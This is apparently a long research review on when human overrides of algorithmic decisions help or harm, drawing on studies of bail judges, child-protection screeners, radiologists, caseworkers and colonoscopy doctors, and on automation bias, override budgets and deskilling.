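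A cap on the number of overrides makes staff choose which cases deserve one. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this choice for a caseworker in homelessness services. In each period, two households need the same place, and the default rule gives it to the more vulnerable one. The caseworker can override the rule when the other household would benefit more, but only *K* times in *T* periods. Half the time, the rule and the caseworker's judgment agree, so an override would gain nothing.

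The best strategy is to override when the gain today is at least as large as the expected value of keeping the override for later. Suppose the caseworker has one override left and two days to go. Tomorrow there is a 50% chance that an override would help, in which case it would add an average of 10 weeks of stable housing. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 weeks, so the caseworker should use it today for a gain of 6 weeks but not for a gain of 4. On the last day, any gain is enough. The required gain is lower when more overrides are left.

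Doubling all the gains also doubles the bar for using an override, so caseworkers should override as often as before. How often they should override depends on how unequal the gains are. Waiting for an enormous gain makes sense when most gains are modest but a few are enormous, but not when they are all much alike. In the two-period version, Pokharel and colleagues calculated that the caseworker should use the override in the first period about 32% of the time for one fairly even spread of gains, and about 20% of the time for a more unequal one. An intensive-care unit might therefore be right to save its overrides while a housing office with the same allowance uses them steadily.

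The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. An earlier study, *Discretionary Trees* (2023), used records from the same system, which covers several kinds of help, from homelessness prevention to permanent housing. The new analysis looks at two of them, emergency shelter and transitional housing. Transitional housing is scarcer and gives more support. No algorithm was advising the caseworkers, so Pokharel and colleagues trained a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household to recover the caseworkers' usual rule, and counted every departure from it as an override.

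Caseworkers' overrides varied with the supply of places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would move someone down from transitional housing to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of moving someone up were 10% higher, though that result was statistically weak. When about six more households than usual had left shelters, the odds of moving someone down were 16% higher and the odds of moving someone up were 16% lower.

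The odds that caseworkers departed from the usual rule were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Departures were more common in October, when the federal budget year begins, than in November, December or June. This would fit caseworkers who use up an allowance of exceptions early because they don't expect a much better use for it later. But households that had waited through the weekend may have been in more unusual situations by Monday, and Pokharel and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations.

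The St. Louis results show that caseworkers' exceptions depend on what is available as well as on the household. However, the results are weak evidence for a numerical cap on exceptions. The study did not directly measure an override budget and used recent departures as a sign of how scarce places were. It also did not measure whether the exceptions helped anyone.

A fixed cap has a more serious problem when a system's errors come in clusters. If a faulty update makes a model misjudge 50 families in a week, a caseworker with five overrides can help only five of them. For a high-risk system in the EU, a cap would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14 if it stopped staff from reversing an output they believed was wrong. It seems better to let staff exceed their allowance, but require a manager to examine both the overrides and the system when they do. If several caseworkers used up their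 overrides in the same week, the manager should probably start with the system.

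## When do human overrides improve decisions?

An override improves a decision when the system was wrong and the operator corrects the error, but it adds a mistake when the system was right. If the system is usually right, operators have many more chances to make a decision worse than to improve it, so they have to be selective about when they step in.

### The break-even point

Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Operators correct a share *c* of its wrong outputs and spoil a share *w* of its right ones. Their overrides raise accuracy only if:

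*e × c > (1 − e) × w*

In other words, *c* must be more than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e* times as large as *w*:

| System's error rate | Wrong outputs in 1,000 cases | Right outputs in 1,000 cases | People must be this many times likelier to overturn a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 800 | More than 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 950 | More than 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 990 | More than 99 |

A team that overturns 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. If the system errs 20% of the time, the team corrects 80 of every 1,000 decisions and spoils 40. If the supplier then cuts the error rate to 5% and the team's override rates stay the same, it corrects 20 and spoils about 48. Its overrides now do more harm than good, even though the team is no worse at its job. In practice both rates, *c* and *w*, would probably change too, because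 an upgrade removes some kinds of error and leaves others, which people may find easier or harder to spot.

In yes-or-no decisions, operators can't correct more outputs than the system gets wrong, so if they override more than twice that number, most of their overrides must be mistakes. For example, if the system is wrong in 1% of cases and operators override 5%, at least four in five overrides change a right decision to a wrong one. An office can use this test only if it knows the system's true error rate, and many don't.

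So far every mistake has counted equally. Suppose instead that wrongly refusing someone money for food does four times as much harm as wrongly paying it. A caseworker should then overturn a refusal if there is more than a 20% chance that it is wrong, because at exactly 20% the expected harm is the same either way (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). To turn an approval into a refusal, the caseworker should be more than 80% sure. In general, an operator should override when:

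*chance that the output is wrong > harm of a wrong override ÷ (harm of a wrong override + harm of a wrong output)*

If 5% of refusals and 5% of approvals are wrong, the bar of 19 falls to 4.75 for refusals and rises to 76 for approvals. An office with these priorities has good reason to let staff reverse refusals much more freely than approvals.

### Bail judges in a large American city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured the effects of overrides in the bail court of a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law lets the judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. For each defendant, the judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain, and can depart from the recommendation for any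 reason. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm because she disagrees about which defendants are risky, or because she agrees about that but wants to release more people overall. Only the first kind of override tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

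Nobody can observe that directly, because some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, where they could hardly miss a hearing or commit a new offence. Simply leaving them out would bias the comparison, since judges don't choose whom to detain at random. The researchers got round this by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost by chance:

1. They took all defendants with a risk score at or below some cut-off. Because of the rota, each judge saw a similar mix of them.
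2. Judges released different shares of this group. A judge who released everyone in it would reveal the group's true misconduct rate.
3. Where no judge was that lenient, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.
4. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

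The answer depends on how the researchers extended the line, but many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend it far. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the rest, the main result hardly changed.

At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is roughly 28 percentage points either way.

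About 15.9% of the people whom judges released went on to commit misconduct. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone, which suggests that the detained people were, if anything, less risky than those the judges released. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, because more people would have been free to commit it.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Stronger and weaker judges overrode it about equally often and at the same points on the risk scale, and they did not differ in experience, political party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

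To find out what did matter, the researchers trained models to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts that the algorithm had. The imitations of stronger and weaker judges performed almost identically. Stronger judges did better than their imitations and weaker judges did worse, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more lenient when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, weaker judges also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

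Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After hearing the case of someone whom police had arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over the following four shifts, while stronger judges did not change. The judge had usually not been the one who released that person, and the crime was little evidence about the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. It fits the arithmetic, since an override that depends on a previous case is about as likely to replace a correct output as a wrong one.

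### The same decision in Wisconsin and Kentucky

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to the judge. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment, the tool whose thresholds were too strict for some places with little violent crime. The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without a deposit, and saw the tool's recommendation in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in a little over 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

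Here too, nobody can know whether a person held on cash bail would have offended if released, but the researchers could still compare the judge's decisions with and without the tool. Defendants were divided at random, so both sets contained the same share of people who would not have offended if released. If the judge released more of these people in one set, the judge must have imposed needless cash bail on that many fewer people in that set.

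Comparing the judge with the tool alone was harder. The tool decided no cases by itself, so the researchers could only work out the best and worst results it might have had. Even so, it would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. The judge was better overall if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. They also tested Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, on the same facts that the tool used, and it was too harsh as well.

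The two bail studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and her co-authors set the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so only its ranking of defendants mattered. The Dane County researchers used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. A score can rank people well and still have a threshold that is too strict. Frequent overrides are then justified, but the county could get much of the same benefit by moving the threshold. The Dane County data also come from a single judge, who may have been one of those whose overrides improve decisions.

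In Kentucky, override rates changed even though judges had no new information about defendants. They could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. Judges had previously been that lenient in only 32% of cases. To override the recommendation, a judge had to give a reason to a court official over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough.

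In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. She adjusted for the fact that some judges had not been using the risk levels before. The recommendation itself increased lenient decisions in these borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Her explanation is that it protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. A judge who wants that protection will avoid good overrides as well as bad ones. This is one of several reasons people who could override a system often don't.

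### When staff know things the system does not

The best evidence for human discretion comes from the child-protection experiment in *Better Together?*, which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in an American county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and investigate about 30%. For a random set of the 4,681 reports in the trial, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based on records the team could already look up.

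Teams could choose whether to use the tool, and they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group. The teams had not investigated more families overall, so the improvement came from choosing different families to investigate.

The workers had all the facts in the score, as well as the caller's account of what was happening to the child now, which the model lacked. Their notes suggest that the score summarized the family's history and left them more time to discuss what had changed. Gains were largest in complicated referrals, including those where the team had said it was unsure.

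The workers also seem to have considered how much a visit would help, whereas the score predicted only how much danger a child was in. A team with a limited number of investigators needs to know both. A family that the agency has already investigated five times may have a high score but gain little from a sixth visit, while a family with a lower score may gain a lot if a violent partner has just moved in.

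The 21% result compares workers who had the tool with workers who did not, so it shows that the tool helped workers. The evidence that workers improved on the algorithm's decisions, which is what matters for overrides, is weaker. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide any cases alone, so they estimated the best it could have done without people. They also estimated whether forcing teams to investigate every child above a certain score would have helped. Both estimates favoured workers who had the tool and were free to ignore it. However, the estimates depend on assumptions about families that nobody visited, much as the bail results depend on assumptions about defendants whom nobody released.

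College advising can be used to test whether staff use facts that a system lacks. In a trial of intensive advising at eleven institutions, software flagged students at risk of failing and advisors decided how to respond. At Georgia State University, 1,037 new students were randomly assigned to either intensive or ordinary advising. The intensive group had better grades after four years and a 7% higher graduation rate after six. Georgia State was the only institution in the trial to find a significant benefit.

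In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined records of 5,269 meetings between five advisors and the intensive group. They compared students who looked alike in the university's data to see whether those who received a particular kind of help later did better or worse than those who did not. If so, the advisor had probably chosen them using information that was missing from the data and relevant to how they did. Five kinds of help showed such a difference, and they made up about two-thirds of everything the advisors did. In their comments, the advisors mentioned family circumstances, money trouble and career plans.

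The test can show that advisors knew something, but not that their help worked. An advisor might send a student to see her instructor after hearing that the student had stopped going to class. The student's low grades would be linked to the advice even if the advice made no difference. Schechtman and her co-authors prove that records alone can never establish that an intervention was expert in the full sense, which would take an experiment. The advisors were also deciding how to respond to an alert, which is not quite the same as overruling one.

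### Two readers of the same X-ray

Radiologists often have extra information too, and many still combine it badly with an AI system's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw either the image alone or the image with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

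The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their answers closer to those predictions, but did not make the answers more accurate on average. Giving them the clinical history, which the system never had, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. The predictions helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong. They also helped when the system was confident that the patient did not have a condition, and did harm when the system was uncertain.

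Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes behind this. Radiologists gave the system's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own judgment even though both came from the same image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%. The system also gives 60%, based only on the same shadow. She has learned nothing new, so her answer should stay at 60%. If she treats the system's prediction as independent evidence, the usual rules of probability would raise her answer to 95%. If she also gives it only half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, the two mistakes partly cancel, but her answer is 85%, which is still far too high.

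The radiologists had been told that the system used only the X-ray, and they had studied 50 examples of its output beforehand. Knowing what a system uses is evidently not enough to stop people from counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and his colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the system alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its answer, and few to a radiologist who can see it. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who can see the system's answer. That is a strong argument for deferral that gives each case one decision-maker, though the system dated from 2019 and a newer one would shift the balance further towards automation.

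Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

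The fall could mean radiologists had learned when to trust the tool, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. By the end, each radiologist was reading almost twice as many scans a month, so the second explanation is at least possible. Patient deaths did not change, which is reassuring, but most wrong overrides would not show up in the number of deaths. An override rate alone is very little evidence of whether the overrides are good.

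### Results across hundreds of experiments

Most experiments on people working with AI show whether adding a person to a system helps, without isolating the effect of overrides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small gap but unlikely to be due to chance. The combination usually beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong.

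Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers experiments with generative AI, and AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The October 2026 version includes 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but again did worse, by 0.35, than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI by itself, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

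The "better of the two" is a demanding standard. Researchers learn whether the person or the system was better only after the experiment, while a hospital has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. Picking the winner afterwards also favours whichever side was lucky. A combination that narrowly misses this standard could still be the sensible choice for an organisation that doesn't know how good its system is. Even so, the same pattern appears in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, which makes it hard to argue that adding a person at the end of the process automatically improves decisions. Green's doubts about policies that require human oversight rest on evidence of this kind.

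These averages are only a rough guide for doctors who use current language models. They mix clinical work with programming, teaching and writing. The analysis also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so the models it covers are probably well behind those that doctors could use by the end of 2026. If models have improved faster than doctors' judgment about when to overrule them, the break-even ratio has gone up and careless overrides do more harm than they did in the experiments. A doctor who has examined the patient may still know something that nobody typed into the model, and a better model won't remove that advantage unless someone gives it the same facts.

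### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The most important condition is complementary information, which is relevant information the operator has and the system does not. A single strong fact can be enough, even when the system is rarely wrong. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications for emergency grants because the applicants missed an appointment, and 5% of the refusals are wrong. Staff phone everyone and find that 40 people were in hospital that day. Of those 40 refusals, 30 were wrong and 10 were right for some other reason. If staff overturn only these 40, they correct 60% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturn about 1% of the right ones. They are then 57 times more likely to overturn a wrong refusal than a right one, which is three times the ratio they need for their overrides to improve decisions.

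The staff in this example succeed partly because they leave the other 960 refusals alone. If they also overturned refusals whenever an applicant sounded honest on the phone, they could easily lose everything they had gained. The weaker bail judges had plenty of extra facts and would have decided better without them. An office can ask staff to name the fact behind each override and say whether the system already had it. It can then check whether overrides that cite a particular fact turn out to be right.

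Skill at overriding seems to be real and fairly stable. When Angelova and her co-authors split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who had done well against the algorithm in the first half tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64. Courts would still find it hard to limit overrides to the good judges. With about 600 cases per judge on average, the researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably identify them. A welfare office with a dozen caseworkers would find it even harder to identify its skilled staff. It might do better to test staff on old cases where it already knows the right answer, and to use the results for training before using them to take away anyone's discretion.

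People also need to find out how their overrides turned out, which is nearly impossible in many jobs. A bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done, and when a released one is arrested again, a different judge usually hears the case. A caseworker who refuses a grant sees only the applicants who appeal. Without other feedback, both will remember the striking cases and learn the wrong lessons from them, as the weaker judges did. The deployer can learn much more because it sees everyone's cases together. If it assigns cases to staff at random, it can use the bail researchers' method. Where mistakes do little harm, it can also approve a small random sample of the applications it would otherwise refuse and see how many were sound. This would show whether staff are overturning the right refusals.

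Finally, some overrides look like errors only because the score leaves out something the organisation cares about. The child-protection teams were right not to follow the score mechanically, because it predicted danger and they also had to consider where a visit would help. In the bail court, judges mostly cannot justify overrides this way, because the law there allows them to consider only misconduct. Racial fairness does not justify the less accurate judges' overrides either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did among defendants who posed the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

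Staff can also excuse a bad override by saying they were pursuing a different aim, and a deployer can't check this afterwards if nobody wrote the aim down. A housing office that wants staff to favour families with a child about to sit exams should say so in advance and count how many of its overrides help those families. If most of them help other people, staff are overriding for some other reason.

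## Why do people who can override a system often not do so?

Operators leave wrong outputs in place for different reasons. Some trust the system too much to check it. Others see the mistake but lack the time or authority to correct it, or expect trouble if they try. Some may have lost the skill to notice mistakes after working with the system for a long time. These problems need different remedies. A caseworker who has stopped reading the files won't catch more mistakes if given more authority, and training won't help one whose manager forbids overrides.

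### Trusting the output too much

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes one of the clearest measurements of automation bias, an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Beside each scan they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

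| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong rating. Each gap in accuracy between correctly and wrongly rated scans is partly due to the help that correct ratings gave, not just the harm from wrong ones.

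The size of the effect in a clinic is hard to estimate. The AI was fictional, no patient's care depended on the answers, and 30% of the later ratings were wrong, far more than in systems that clinics use. So many errors gave the radiologists an unusually good chance to become suspicious. They might check even less carefully if a system were nearly always right, and EDPS warns that people tend to become less vigilant when obvious failures are rare.

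In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, and very experienced readers did better than inexperienced ones when the AI wrongly marked a bulge. Inexperienced readers called 23% of these scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without it. Each group supplied only 30 of these ratings, so this is weak evidence that experience gives full protection.

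People can also miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. In a benefits office, a similar effect would mean that caseworkers looked less carefully at applications the system hadn't flagged, and few offices check whether this happens.

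The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not protect them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Half could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious mistakes in three of the cases, and the other half could consult an unaltered model. The first group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

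The problem also arises with human advice. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI system. An office that adds a second reviewer should therefore have that person judge the case before seeing the first answer.

### Intervening in the wrong places

Some people override a system often and still leave its worst errors uncorrected. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant received 20 profiles with recommended predictions from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the recommendations, while the other could change them and earned more for accurate answers.

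The second group could change the recommendations and changed 63% of them. Their predictions missed the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that could change nothing. Sele and Chugunova also examined the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved these recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3.

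The participants were active, so inattention alone can't explain the result. A likelier explanation is that they had only the nine facts in the profile, which the model also had. The model's worst errors presumably concerned pupils whose results were unusual for their profile, so those recommendations would have looked reasonable. Participants also got no feedback, so they could not learn from their mistakes. The power to override can evidently make people more confident without improving their decisions. Participants who could change the recommendations rated their confidence in their answers at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the other group.

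Experts with more information may be harder to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score came from one of two models, picked at random. The models were similarly accurate but trained on slightly different years of data, and they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. If officers followed the score, an applicant's chances would depend on which model supplied it.

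Among applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out an effect much above one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so even a one-point effect would have improved their chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against heavy reliance on the score than against a modest influence that would still be unfair.

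Lee and colleagues could not tell whether officers ignored the score or used it while discounting small differences. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no cut-off, and the officers also had recommendation letters that the models lacked. A radiologist who is shown an answer to confirm works under quite different conditions.

Officers in the experiment saw a single score and no sign that another model disagreed, so despite its title, it did not test whether people decide better when a system displays its uncertainty. EDPS recommends showing operators how confident a system is, and Sánchez also favours making uncertainty explicit, but neither cites a test of whether this helps people catch more errors. Displaying confidence could also backfire if the system were overconfident about an unusual group, such as applicants without a fixed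 address, because caseworkers would be less careful with the very cases that need their attention.

### Time, authority and blame

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers used it when deciding whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but they made the final decision. EDPS says that officers frequently followed the tool and calls this a classic case of automation bias, but it gives no figure and its source is a 2019 news article. Officers who followed HART may have deferred to it, or they may have read the file and agreed, so the case is better evidence that observers worried about deference than that officers deferred.

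The Polish job centres are a stronger example of an organisation deterring its own staff from overriding a system, because some managers there discouraged or forbade overrides. EDPS also lists heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and results that advisers found hard to assess. Because these obstacles were all present at once, it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Even without the managers' ban, overworked advisers would still have lacked the time to question a category.

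Performance targets can leave people too little time to review a system's decisions, even without a formal time limit. Under Australia's robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but management rewarded the number of notices they issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar pressure on a small scale. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly. The researchers did not compare different time limits or measure how many errors people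 caught, so the workshops provide little evidence about how much time is enough.

Operators may also use their authority to serve their employer instead of the people affected. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. More freedom to override would not have helped rejected applicants much if staff believed the company wanted them rejected.

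Blame affects the decision even when an operator has enough time and wants to get it right. Suppose overriding a correct output and following a wrong one do equal harm, but she expects four times as much blame for the wrong override. To protect herself, she would override only if she were at least 80% sure the output was wrong, and would knowingly leave in place any output she thought had a 50% to 80% chance of being wrong.

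Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. According to a September 2026 opinion article he cites, the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Until courts settle what a reasonable doctor should do, a hospital can at least tell its staff which decisions it will defend.

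### Losing the skill to disagree

People who rely on a system for long enough may get worse at the task, and so less able to spot the system's mistakes or take over when it fails. The best-known evidence, which Sánchez reviews, is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, the doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas, which can become cancer. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some procedures without it.

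The researchers looked only at procedures without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, and both periods were short. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the patients examined without it would have had fewer growths to find. A seasonal change could have had a similar effect. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but the study cannot establish that the AI caused it or that it lasted.

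A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across:

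| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that withdraws a system permanently more than one whose system fails suddenly, because doctors at the second hospital would have to work unaided straight away.

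The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the measure left out small growths, which AI is best at finding. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they had never relied on it enough to lose much. Neither study followed people who had learned the job with AI from the beginning and had no earlier skill to return to.

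### What makes the power real

These causes suggest six conditions for an override that people can use in practice. Researchers and regulators recommend most of them but have tested few directly.

| Condition | In a benefits office | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time per case | A caseworker can read the file before deciding | Recommended |
| Access to the underlying facts | They can see the documents and phone the applicant | Partly tested |
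| Authority to act without permission | They can change the result themselves | Recommended, with some indirect evidence |
| Protection for reasonable overrides | Their manager defends a sound decision that turns out badly | Recommended, with some indirect evidence |
| Practice without the system | They regularly decide some cases unaided | Recommended |
| A maintained fallback | Enough trained staff can take over if the system stops | Recommended |

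The evidence is strongest for giving people access to facts. Radiologists made fewer errors when they saw a patient's history that the AI lacked, while Sele and Chugunova's participants, who had no extra facts, made the predictions worse. An explanation of the output is a poor substitute. For example, a caseworker can do more with a payslip than with a sentence about how much income contributed to the score. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and their choices were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Another study EDPS cites, though, found that simple explanations could reduce overreliance when the task was hard.

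The evidence on how limits to staff's authority affect overrides is mixed. Managers' restrictions undermined overrides in the Polish job centres. But Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study of an American child-welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The approval requirement evidently didn't stop every good override, though the study doesn't show how many more there would have been without it.

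Albright's Kentucky bail study is indirect evidence that people would override more readily if they were protected, since it did not test a promise to defend those who depart from a recommendation. An office that makes such a promise should probably limit it to overrides that name a relevant fact, whatever the outcome, because otherwise it would also be defending prejudice and guesswork.

The colonoscopy studies measured changes in doctors' skill but didn't test whether regular practice preserves it, so they don't show whether a doctor needs one unaided procedure in ten or one in three. Unaided practice also means that some patients go without a tool that might have helped them. Hospitals could make this less common by having doctors practise on recorded cases, though that may preserve less of the skill. A fallback is even harder to test, because an organisation would have to switch its system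 off and see whether the work continued. It could do this for a day with low-risk cases, and would learn more than from a written plan.

Training should be added to these conditions if it includes the system's mistakes. EDPS cites research on industrial control rooms which found that people who had seen failures during training showed less automation bias. Twenty hours of general instruction did not protect the doctors in Sánchez's review, so an office would probably do better to spend training time on real cases that its own system got wrong.

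### Telling a good system from an inattentive operator

Spanish police accepted the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit that EDPS cites. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that users of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Such high rates could reflect either careful review or automatic approval. If a system is right 97% of the time, careful staff should agree with it about that often, and staff who click "confirm" without reading would agree even more often.

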